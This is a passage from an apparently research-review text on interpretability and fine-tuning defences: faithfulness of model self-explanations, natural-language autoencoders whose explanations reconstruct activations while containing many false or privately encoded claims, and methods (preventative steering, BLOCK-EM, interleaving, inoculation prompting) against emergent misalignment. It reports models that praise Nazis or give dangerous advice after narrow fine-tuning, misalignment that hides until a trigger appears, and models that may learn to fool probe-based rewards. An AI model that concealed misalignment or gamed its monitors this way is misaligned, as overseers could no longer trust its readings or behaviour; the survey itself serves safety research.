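- *counterfactual*, in which it edits the text to reverse the classification ("I love waking up early").

An explanation counts as faithful if making the change it indicates alters the model's classification. To create training examples, Doi and colleagues blanked out each word in turn and found the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's own answer. They trained two versions of Tulu-2, with 7 and 13 billion weights, to produce explanations based on that word. The table gives the percentage of faithful explanations for the larger model when it classified short social media posts as positive or negative. The last column gives the percentage for the training examples, measured on a separate sample.

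| Style | Before training | After training | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 14.0% | 25.5% | 30.4% |
| Redaction | 11.0% | 20.4% | 30.4% |
| Counterfactual | 30.3% | 59.5% | 43.5% |

Removing even the most influential word usually leaves the classification unchanged, so a score of 25.5% is better than it looks. The main limitation of the training data is that its explanations are limited to one word, so they can't capture the many decisions that depend on several words together.

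Training mostly improved faithfulness, but on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the faithfulness of the larger model's counterfactual explanations fell from 24.3% to 19.2%. As a control, the researchers trained models on the correct classifications instead of explanations. This usually improved faithfulness by less than a percentage point or reduced it.

Gains also carried over between styles. On the social media posts, a model trained only to name important words got better at blanking them out and at writing counterfactual edits. Copying the form of its training examples can't explain this, because it had learned to produce single words and the new tasks required whole sentences. When the same model named important words in news headlines, it chose words such as "Iraq" and "Stocks" rather than the emotional words it had learned from.

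Other kinds of transfer were more limited. When the models could use any number of words, attribution scores roughly doubled after training, from 23.4% to 43.5% for the larger model. Longer lists make it easier to change a classification, so the researchers also compared explanations of equal length, and only attribution improved consistently. Attribution was also the only style that transferred reliably to new classification tasks. A model trained on the social media posts gained 7.2 percentage points on the sentence task and 4.4 on news topics.

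### Better explanations, same behaviour

These studies test whether explanations generalise to new questions, new styles or newly learned behaviour, but not whether training a model to explain itself improves its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Guo and colleagues designed their loss to keep behaviour unchanged. A model can learn to report that it follows bad hints and still follow them, just as the bird classifier's heat map correctly highlights the background without stopping the classifier from relying on it.

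Guo and colleagues provide some incidental evidence about behaviour. They gave standard tests to two models trained on explanations alongside other data. Most scores stayed within about two percentage points of the original model's, and a few rose. But the model trained on explanations about refusals fell from 87.3% to 82.6% on grade-school maths and from 54.5% to 47.8% on a test of truthfulness. Its other training data was ordinary web text, which may have caused some of the loss.

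In Doi and colleagues' study, behaviour changed more than their summary suggests. They report no significant drop in classification accuracy, but the larger model's accuracy on the sentence task fell from 81.4% to between 65.3% and 70.3%, depending on the style of explanation it had learned. With one style, its accuracy on news topics also fell, from 81.5% to 59.7%. On the social media posts, its accuracy rose from 71.2% to between 77.3% and 79.5%. These were familiar tasks, so the figures are not evidence for or against generalisation.

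Such changes also make the faithfulness score harder to interpret, because it counts how often an edit alters the classification. A model whose classifications had become less stable would score higher even if it were no better at identifying the words that matter to them. Blanking out a random word and counting how often the classification changes would help separate the two effects.

Li and colleagues suggest that training could also work in the opposite direction, by changing a model's behaviour to match its explanations. If a model wrongly claims that a hint made no difference, developers could train it to ignore the hint instead of correcting the claim. This would aim to improve behaviour directly, but Li and colleagues do not test it.

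## Can an explanation of a model's activations pass its test and still be false?

Researchers can also train a second model to describe the first model's activations in words. The model under study stays fixed, whereas in the work on introspective coupling it changed as it learned to explain itself. Nobody knows exactly what an activation means, so there are no correct descriptions to train on. A natural-language autoencoder instead scores each description on how well another model can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and used it to audit Claude models before release.

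### From activation to text and back

The method needs two modified copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short pieces of text about it. The reconstructor sees only that text and outputs its estimate of the activation. If h is the activation and z is the text, training minimises the average of

‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

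which is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns to predict h directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, and a smaller distance earns it a higher reward.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so they first fine-tuned both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts that produced the activations. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style of those summaries.

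They report quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's average error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If the reconstructor's error is 0.3 and the error from guessing the average is 1.0, the fraction is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The explanations have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In a separate test, auditors had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than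 3% without one, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They found that the explanations contained many false claims about the input text, especially about specific details. They recommend reading explanations for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several points in a text, and confirming findings by other methods. Claims about the input can be checked against the input itself, but no such check exists for claims about what the model is thinking.

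### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the text is enough to identify the activation. A cloakroom ticket likewise lets the attendant find your coat without describing it. Even a ticket that said "red" for a blue coat would work if the attendant knew how the tickets were assigned.

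*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that explanations can identify a model's activations even when most of their claims are false. The researchers trained two autoencoders on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries by Claude and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. But when a language model checked their claims against the source texts, it judged only 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's.

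A few true words may account for most of the explained variance. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even in its false summaries, and an autoencoder started from only the paragraph about the last word explained 67% of the variance. The false claims may also vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn. In a side experiment, the researchers ended every starting summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed it within 100 steps, probably because a sentence that never changes can't help distinguish activations. Training may not remove false claims that vary with the text, since they can help the reconstructor.

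An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggests, but doesn't establish, that explanations can still capture something real about a model's state. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers edited the explanation of its activation to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to Claude's own activation. About half the time, Claude then changed its rhyme as intended. Šekrst and Geld point out, about a similar experiment on rewards, that the difference carries the content of the edit into the model. The model may respond to that content much as it would to a prompt, whether or not the original explanation described its state correctly.

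### Flipping one claim

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. The audit first puts reconstruction quality on a common scale:

score = (cosine − floor) / (1 − floor)

The cosine measures how closely the rebuilt activation points in the same direction as the original, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation. The floor is the average cosine between rebuilt activations and the wrong originals. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a floor of 0.2, for example, a cosine of 0.8 gives a score of 0.75.

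A language model then changes one claim in the explanation and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose an explanation that mentions "a report from 2019" scores 0.84. If changing the year to 2016 lowers the score to 0.83, the reconstruction hardly depended on the year. Dingeto calls a claim *grounded* when the drop exceeds a threshold such as 0.05, so the year would count as grounded if the score fell to 0.72 instead.

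Explanations from the autoencoder that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B scored an average of 0.84 on web text. Of 1,517 specific claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. A high score is therefore hardly any evidence for a particular detail. The ungrounded claims aren't necessarily false, though, because a claim can be true without affecting the reconstruction.

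Dingeto calls the figure of about 2% a lower bound because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. In a control that added topics to explanations and ranked them by score, the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The flip test therefore probably misses some claims that do reflect the activation. Careless edits make the figure too high. One language model changed more than the intended claim in about a third of its edits, which inflated the grounded share roughly sevenfold. The final audit used another model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

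The score seems to depend mainly on the explanation's general meaning. Paraphrasing lowered it only from 0.84 to 0.75, but masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French had little effect, which is evidence against a hidden code in their autoencoders. Many of the specific details may not be in the activation, in which case a verbaliser that writes them has to make them up. After correcting for chance, probes recovered specific facts from single activations with about 6% accuracy, compared with about 18% for the general topic.

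Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reached a similar result by a different method. They checked the claims in explanations from all four released autoencoders against the source texts and found that between 76% and 93% were unsupported or contradicted. For a text that gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation got the theme right but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Another model could still use the explanations to pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time.

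An unsupported claim can still be right about the activation, since a model may represent something its input never mentions, such as a word it expects next. But that is unlikely to explain three different wrong names.

### False wording that the reconstructor understands

It is hard to know exactly what an activation contains on real text, so Dingeto trained small models from scratch on stories made from a template. Each story has a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation comes from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending, so it can't contain the last two.

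In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The verbaliser wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror, then painted and found a shell, yet this explanation scored 0.94. The table shows what happened when Dingeto changed each word.

| Word in the explanation | Word in the story | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
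| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

Three false words matter a lot and the only true word hardly does. "Paint" can't be a mistaken description of the juggling, because the model hadn't read about it yet. The verbaliser and reconstructor were trained together, so training could produce any wording that worked for both. If the verbaliser always wrote "mirror" for a compass, the reconstructor could learn to rebuild a compass story from "mirror".

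Such private wording appeared in all five runs of ordinary training. Where it appeared, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true claims.

To check that the wording was private, Dingeto trained another reconstructor without using the pair's explanations. For the parts of the story with private wording, the grounded share fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, though they should have lost their grounding too if the new reconstructor had simply been worse. The original reconstructor had therefore given high scores to wording that only it could decode.

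The released Qwen autoencoder fails differently. Its score holds up under paraphrasing, which one would not expect if its explanations used a private code, and the details they leave out seem to be largely absent from the activation.

### Can a better reader fix this?

Dingeto first tried rewarding the Qwen verbaliser for grounded claims. The reward rose, but the separate claim-by-claim audit found no improvement. The verbaliser had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

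Other changes to the reader have worked better. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded claims that a language model could verify against the text and penalised claims it could show to be false. After 500 steps of ordinary training, just 50 steps with this change made the claims substantially more accurate. Longer use made the explanations vague and full of hedges. They also found that extended ordinary training could make explanations less useful for some auditing tasks even as reconstruction improved.

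Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the text describes it only as horizontal. This rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, as all four do, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the text gets no extra reward. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. The description "horizontal" helps with this, so the verbaliser is rewarded for it. Across three models, the explanations kept much of their gain in usefulness, while unsupported claims grew less than under ordinary training.

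These results show that training the reader can reduce false claims. But the truth reward covers only claims that someone can check against the text, and no reader can recover information that the activation doesn't contain. Developers have to train the target model to make such information available.

### Training the model to keep information readable

Dingeto found that training the target model to move its activations closer to their reconstructions removes information from them. Any information the reader fails to recover counts as an error, and the model can lower that error by no longer storing the information. Even newly trained probes could not find what was lost, although the model predicted text as well as before.

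Dingeto's alternative is RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors). It attaches small linear classifiers, called heads, to one layer of the target model and trains them with it, using the loss

loss = L_LM(θ) + w × L_heads(h(θ), y)

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text, θ is the target model's weights, h(θ) is the activation, and w sets how much the heads count. The heads' targets, y, are facts that developers chose in advance, such as the place and object in a story. L_heads is large when the heads fail to predict those facts from the activation. Training an autoencoder changes only the verbaliser and reconstructor, whereas RECAP changes θ. Because y comes from the text and not from the model's own reconstruction, the model can't lower the loss by erasing the content.

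The model could still learn to encode the content in a way that only the heads trained with it could read, so Dingeto measured the results only with new probes. In the story models and a second set of invented stories about a marketplace, these probes recovered the chosen content perfectly in all five runs. The loss on text rose by 0.001 nats, which means that the model gives the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average. New autoencoders trained on these models produced explanations that gave the chosen content correctly almost every time, and no private wording appeared. For Mia's story, the new explanation correctly included the forest and the compass, and changing either word lowered the score by more than 0.3. The explanation still included a made-up ending, but changing the ending did not affect the score.

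The next test used Pythia-160M, a pretrained language model with 160 million weights. The heads had to predict which of 64 common words had appeared in the recent text. The table compares the results with those of a control model trained further on the same text without heads. The probe score is how often a probe ranks a case with the word above one without it (0.5 is chance).

| | Control | RECAP |
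|---|---|---|
| New probe's score | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words in the explanation that were true | 0–6% | 44–46% |
| Words present in the text that the explanation named | 7% | 29% |

The model's loss rose by about 0.010 nats, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.015 to +0.034, so the true increase could be zero or several times larger. Keeping 512 words readable raised the loss much more, by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. An early attempt with 512 words failed because most of the words were rare, so the heads could achieve a low loss of their own by always predicting "absent". New probes showed that nothing had become readable. Giving more weight to the cases where a word was present fixed this.

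On the RECAP model, a probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% on the control. The explanations improved much less. More than half of the words they stated were still false, and the grounded share exceeded the true share by 33 points, compared with 42 in the control. A probe that found as many of the present words as the verbaliser did was right about 80% of the time, so the information was available. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap. Dingeto concludes that people should use the probe to check the explanation instead of trusting the text.

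### How much this evidence supports

Dingeto wrote both the audit and RECAP alone. The audit covers only one released autoencoder, but Lek and colleagues and the experiment with false summaries independently support its main conclusion, that an explanation can produce a good reconstruction even when most of its details are false. RECAP has less support, because its evidence comes from invented stories and one very small language model, and many of its results come from a single training run.

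Developers also have to choose the content in advance. Words that the heads didn't cover were no easier to read than in the control. RECAP needs labels for the chosen content, and while it is trivial to label whether a word has appeared, it is much harder to label whether a model intends to deceive someone.

The readability fades if later training leaves out the heads. After 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the probe scores had fallen to about 0.84, and by 2,000 steps they were close to the control's. Using the heads on every tenth step preserved most of the benefit. Since developers usually train a model in several stages, they would need to keep using the heads in the later stages.

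RECAP also shows only that the model stores the chosen content, not that the model uses it. When Dingeto replaced the activation that held the content, the model's behaviour barely changed. A model could therefore keep a readable copy of a fact without using that copy to make its decisions. Dingeto did not test whether RECAP improves performance on unfamiliar tasks. He measured general ability by the loss on held-out text, where the best result was to do no worse than the control.

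## Does blocking an unwanted concept during fine-tuning stop it from spreading to other behaviour?

RECAP keeps chosen content readable in a model's activations but hardly changes how the model behaves. Other methods control what a model learns from fine-tuning data by acting on its internal concepts. Researchers usually test these methods on emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

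### One narrow task, two ways to learn it

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about the flaws. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. About 20% of the model's responses were misaligned, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026).

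A model can fit these training answers by learning to write insecure code, or by becoming an assistant that harms its users. Either way it writes the same code, but its answers to other questions differ. Similarly, a classifier that uses the bird and one that uses the background agree until someone swaps the backgrounds. The defences aim to let the model learn the narrow task without the broad trait. Insecure code is a useful test case even though few developers want it, because training data often mix something useful with something harmful, and a narrow task that is itself harmful tests the defences hard.

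Emergent misalignment is also sensitive to small details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to reverse it almost at once, but the researchers later traced most of this effect to differences in response length.

### Supplying the trait during training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025. It starts from a concept direction for the unwanted trait, such as "evil". Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, computed this direction from a model's answers in an evil persona and in an opposite one. Throughout fine-tuning, they added the direction to the activations at one layer:

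h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the activation, v is the trait direction and α sets the strength. After training, they stopped adding it.

Adding evil to a model's activations during fine-tuning can prevent the model from becoming more evil, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the activations start at 0 along the evil direction, and the model predicts the bad examples best when they are at 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the activations reach 5. If researchers add 5 throughout training, changing the weights this way doesn't improve the predictions, so the activations return to 0 when the addition stops. If they add 8, training changes the weights to shift the activations by −3, and the final model is less evil than the original.

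Grant and colleagues measured a reversal of this kind. During ordinary fine-tuning on evil text, the training signal pushed activations further along the evil direction, but with steering it pushed them back. The same reversal occurred for all six traits they tested on one model. Steering with a random vector of the same size left 98% of the evil behaviour in place, so the direction has to match the trait. The reversal is only part of the explanation, because steering still gave some protection when the researchers removed the part of the training signal that lay along the evil direction.

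Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested the method on a more ordinary problem. A model that learns new facts may also learn to state things it is unsure of. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events more recent than its original training data. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. With enough preventative steering to return hallucination to its original level, accuracy was 79%. Subtracting the hallucination direction after training had the same effect on hallucination but cut accuracy to 37%. It also substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while preventative steering preserved that score.

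Steering worked less well in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026). MMLU scores again changed little, but at the strongest setting at least 70% of the hallucination trait remained in all three models, and steering changed how often the models refused harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues steered at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, which may partly explain the different results.

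### Penalising a feature only when it grows

Preventative steering needs someone to name the trait in advance. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, instead search for the features that cause the misalignment. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until it became broadly misaligned, then compared it with the original using a sparse autoencoder with more than 60,000 features. The search has three stages:

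1. Find the features whose average activation rose or fell most between the original and the misaligned model.
2. Keep those that work in both directions, so that pushing the feature one way makes the original model misaligned and pushing it the other way repairs the misaligned one.
3. Rank the remaining features by how strongly they affect behaviour before the model's answers become incoherent.

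This left 20 features. In a fresh fine-tuning run, they compared each feature's activation z with its activation z⁰ in a frozen copy of the original model, and minimised

loss = task loss + λ × average of [ Σ_K⁺ max(0, z − z⁰)² + Σ_K⁻ max(0, z⁰ − z)² ]

K⁺ contains the features that rose in the misaligned model, and K⁻ contains those that fell. The average is over the tokens of the training answers. If a feature in K⁺ has an activation of 2 in the original model and 5 in the new one, it adds 9 to the penalty. If its activation drops to 1, the feature adds nothing. The penalty therefore applies only when fine-tuning moves a feature in the direction associated with misalignment.

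After ordinary fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of general test questions, compared with 0% before it. A λ of 1,000 reduced this to 21%, and a λ of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. When the researchers also froze the layers after the one they were blocking, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no loss of coherence.

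Blocking the same 20 features also worked on other data. With a λ of 13,000, it reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad training data. Incoherent answers increased by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task, which was to give bad answers in the chosen subject, fell by a relative 4.14%. Blocking random features did not have this effect, and blocking features chosen only by how much they had changed produced at most part of the reduction.

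These results come from a single pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even at high values of λ. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered whether later layers had learned to work around the block, but misalignment still returned when those layers were frozen. It disappeared when they replaced the activation at the blocked layer with the original model's as each token was generated, so the harmful signal was already present at that layer. They searched the layer again and found further features that could steer the model towards misalignment. Blocking both sets of features kept misalignment lower during long training. Most likely, the model had come to rely on other features at or before the same layer in place of the blocked ones.

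### Five defences on four criteria

A defence can easily prevent broad misalignment by preventing the model from learning anything. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, therefore judged defences on four criteria. A good defence should prevent broad misalignment, let the model learn the narrow harmful task, let it learn harmless tasks and keep its answers coherent. They compared five:

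- a *KL penalty* on drift from the original model's output probabilities;
- an *activation penalty* on drift in the activations at every fifth layer;
- *preventative steering* with an "evil" direction;
- *inoculation prompting*, in which an instruction to be evil and malicious accompanies the training examples and is absent afterwards;
- *interleaving*, which mixes harmless conversations into the training data.

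For interleaving, they tried random conversations and a more selective method. It scores each conversation by

(loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / loss of aligned model

with a small constant in the denominator for stability. If an answer has a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and an average of 1.5 under several misaligned ones, its score is 0.5. Training on high-scoring answers favours the aligned model's behaviour. The misaligned models had learned from different datasets than the one under test, as they would if a customer supplied new data. The researchers also removed refusals, which tended to make models incoherent.

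The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first three columns are averages over four training sets: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. The last column is accuracy on algebra problems in which symbols such as + and × have swapped meanings. Interleaving added 5% more data.

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Incoherent answers | Bad answers on the narrow task | Swapped algebra |
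|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 37.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 39.2% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 38.4% |
| Random interleaving | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 38.2% |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 38.5% |

Preventative steering prevented more broad misalignment than any other method tested, but the model also learned less of the narrow task. Selected interleaving prevented almost as much and still let the model learn the narrow task fully, and Kaczér and colleagues judged it the best method overall. The model trained with interleaving gave less coherent answers than the steered model, but more coherent answers than a model trained with no defence. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean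 little.

The methods differed more in a reinforcement learning experiment on grade-school maths. Ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With steering at the strength used above, accuracy fell to 38.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.0% with an inoculation prompt and 91.3% with random interleaving. Steering probably did so much harm because the model had to learn from its own attempts, which it made with the evil direction added. In ordinary fine-tuning, the answers come from the dataset.

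The ranking was less clear in a model with 32 billion weights. Selected interleaving and inoculation prompting both left about 4.5% broad misalignment, and steering left 0.6%. But steering also cut bad answers on the narrow task from 44.4% to 13.1%, while selected interleaving left them at 40.7%. Adding more selected data reduced broad misalignment further.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that BLOCK-EM balanced safety and performance on the narrow task better than inoculation prompting, preventative steering or a KL penalty. They did not test interleaving, and Kaczér and colleagues did not test BLOCK-EM, so these results don't establish whether BLOCK-EM or interleaving is better.

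### What access to the internals adds

Inoculation prompting and interleaving need no knowledge of a model's internal concepts. An inoculation prompt works much like preventative steering, since it supplies the trait during training so that the weights don't have to change as much to produce it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that one instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings. A method that requires access to the activations therefore needs some advantage over these two methods.

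Preventative steering has the advantage that it can supply traits a prompt can't produce. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested three such cases in *Inoculation Adapters*: writing in a cipher the model didn't know, hate speech the model refused to write, and sycophancy in a model that had never learned to follow instructions reliably. Preventative steering worked well in two of the three, while inoculation prompting was among the worst methods.

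Their own method worked in all three. They train a small add-on to have the unwanted trait, keep it attached and unchanged while the model learns the task, and then discard it. This requires access to the weights, but not identifying a concept in the activations. Averaged over nine experiments, add-ons of this kind gave the best trade-offs, though the confidence intervals were wide. So even where prompts fail, a solution doesn't necessarily require understanding the model's internals.

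Preventative steering can also reduce a trait the model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued to train an evil model on evil text, steering lowered its 0-to-100 evil score by 61.0 points compared with training without a defence. Inoculation prompts drawn from a set of three lowered it by 0.7 points, and single fixed prompts lowered it slightly more.

The simpler methods may hide misalignment instead of preventing it, which is their most serious weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. With 20% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary test questions were misaligned. When they asked for the answers as a Python string, which resembled the training code, 22.3% were misaligned. They call this conditional misalignment. They also found it after inoculation prompting, where prompts similar in form to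 the training prompt brought the behaviour back even when their meaning was the opposite.

This weakens the case for interleaving. Kaczér and colleagues measured broad misalignment with general questions, without adding cues from the training data, so some of the improvement may disappear when such cues are present. Their mixtures also contained far more bad data than harmless data, so Dubiński and colleagues' figures don't apply directly to them.

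Dubiński and colleagues did not include BLOCK-EM or preventative steering in this test, so it is unknown whether either would do better. Preventative steering may not, because what a steered model has learned also depends partly on context. When Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt after training with steering, most of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared.

Access to activations may at least help find the triggers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that bring back the most bad behaviour produce activations closer to those of the original inoculation prompt than other prompts do. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than text similarity did. Auditors could use it to decide which prompts to test first.

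### Learning maths from a pirate

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published by the interpretability tools company Goodfire, its employee Thomas McGrath gives the example of a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate speech. The model gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. Developers who want only the maths could find the directions for pirate speech and remove them from the gradient, which determines how training changes the model. McGrath writes that this fails because the data still require pirate speech, so the model learns another way to represent it. He recommends methods that follow the principle of "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes the gradient).

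The reasoning applies to any attempt to block a concept. Training tends to follow the easiest path to a lower loss. If the model can predict the training answers only by using the blocked concept, then getting around the block is the only way to improve, and the block has to withstand all the pressure that training applies. If another solution fits the data about equally well, the block only has to make the unwanted solution less attractive than the other one. Blocks should therefore hold better against emergent misalignment than against pirate speech. A model can give bad financial advice without being malicious in general, but it can't predict pirate words without representing how pirates talk. (The same concern applies to rewards based on a probe, which a model may learn to fool.)

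Several of the results fit this argument. The KL penalty discourages any large change from the original model, but the swapped algebra requires one. No solution satisfied both, and the model learned nothing. A block can therefore withstand the pressure to get around it, but also prevent the model from learning the task.

Preventative steering affected some narrow tasks much more than others. The 7-billion-weight model wrote insecure code about as often with steering (51.3%) as without it (51.6%), but steering cut bad legal advice from 22.7% to 3.9%. This may be because the model could learn to write insecure code without the evil direction but needed it to learn to give bad legal advice.

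Misalignment may return in BLOCK-EM because the narrow solution fits the data slightly worse than the broad one. Soligo and colleagues, as cited in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), argue that the broad solution is more stable and gives a lower loss. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The task loss rose only modestly under BLOCK-EM, so the narrow solution's disadvantage may be small. It could still matter over many passes through the data, because each pass gives training another chance to find features that the penalty doesn't cover.

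Where the block is applied also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers identified a small set of directions linked to misalignment and removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment was 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when they removed the same number of random directions. Removing the misalignment-linked directions from the weight gradient instead had no effect, as McGrath's account predicts.

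Yet if the data allowed a narrow solution, as the argument assumes for emergent misalignment, that was not enough to make the gradient edit work. The likely explanation is that strengthening the directions can still lower the loss when only the gradient is edited, so the incentive to strengthen them remains. When the directions are missing from the activations, strengthening them can't lower the loss.

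Another way around the problem is preventative steering, which supplies the trait during fine-tuning. If a steering vector already produces the pirate speech, the weights can fit the data without learning to produce it. Grant and colleagues found that this method reduced pirate speech as well as evil, so a concept that the data require can sometimes be blocked.

Blocking an unwanted trait is harder when the model still has to learn something else from the same text. Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil text written entirely in capital letters and tried to keep the capitals while blocking the evil. At matched settings, steering reduced the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5, and inoculation prompting reduced it to 31.5. But the share of text in capitals also fell, from 99.4% without a defence to 50.8% with steering and 54.8% with inoculation prompting. Stronger settings removed nearly all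 the evil but also blocked the capitals.

The cipher experiment by Riché and colleagues was more encouraging. All the training answers were in enciphered French, so a model could fit them only by using the cipher. With the add-on attached during training, the model learned to answer in ordinary French, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data, and did not reliably learn the cipher.

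## Does scoring a model by its internal readings change its behaviour or only the readings?

BLOCK-EM penalises chosen features when fine-tuning pushes them towards misalignment. Researchers have also scored models by their internal readings to correct behaviour that a model already has, or that its ordinary reward encourages. Training then optimises the reading directly, so a model can learn to change the reading without changing its behaviour. These experiments therefore have to measure the trained model's behaviour separately from the detectors' readings.

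### "Do not express" and "do not rely"

Fel and colleagues at Goodfire turn the distinction between expressing a concept and relying on it into two training instructions. "Do not express this concept" suits harmful content, which a chatbot should recognise but not produce. "Do not rely on this concept" suits a model that screens résumés, which may register an applicant's gender but shouldn't base its score on it. Both add λ times a violation, ω, to the task loss, but they measure ω differently.

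For expression, a reader such as a probe gives each token of the model's output a concept score c. The violation is the average over outputs of

ρ(c₁) + γ ρ(c₂) + γ² ρ(c₃) + …

Here ρ converts a score into a non-negative penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, makes later tokens count less. The reader can use activations from the model being trained, a frozen copy, or a different model that receives the same text. Training can lower the penalty by making high-scoring text less likely. If the gradient passes through the score, training can also change the activations directly, so that the same text scores lower.

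An outside reader can't measure reliance. Anyone can see that a résumé mentions gender, but whether gender affects the score depends on the screening model's own computation. The violation is therefore

ω = average of ν(z, v)²

where z is an activation, v is the concept direction and ν measures how much the model's output depends on the position of z along v. The simplest choice for ν is the slope of the output along v. A variant called gradient × input multiplies that slope by the activation's position along v, and another swaps in the position from a different example and records how much the output changes.

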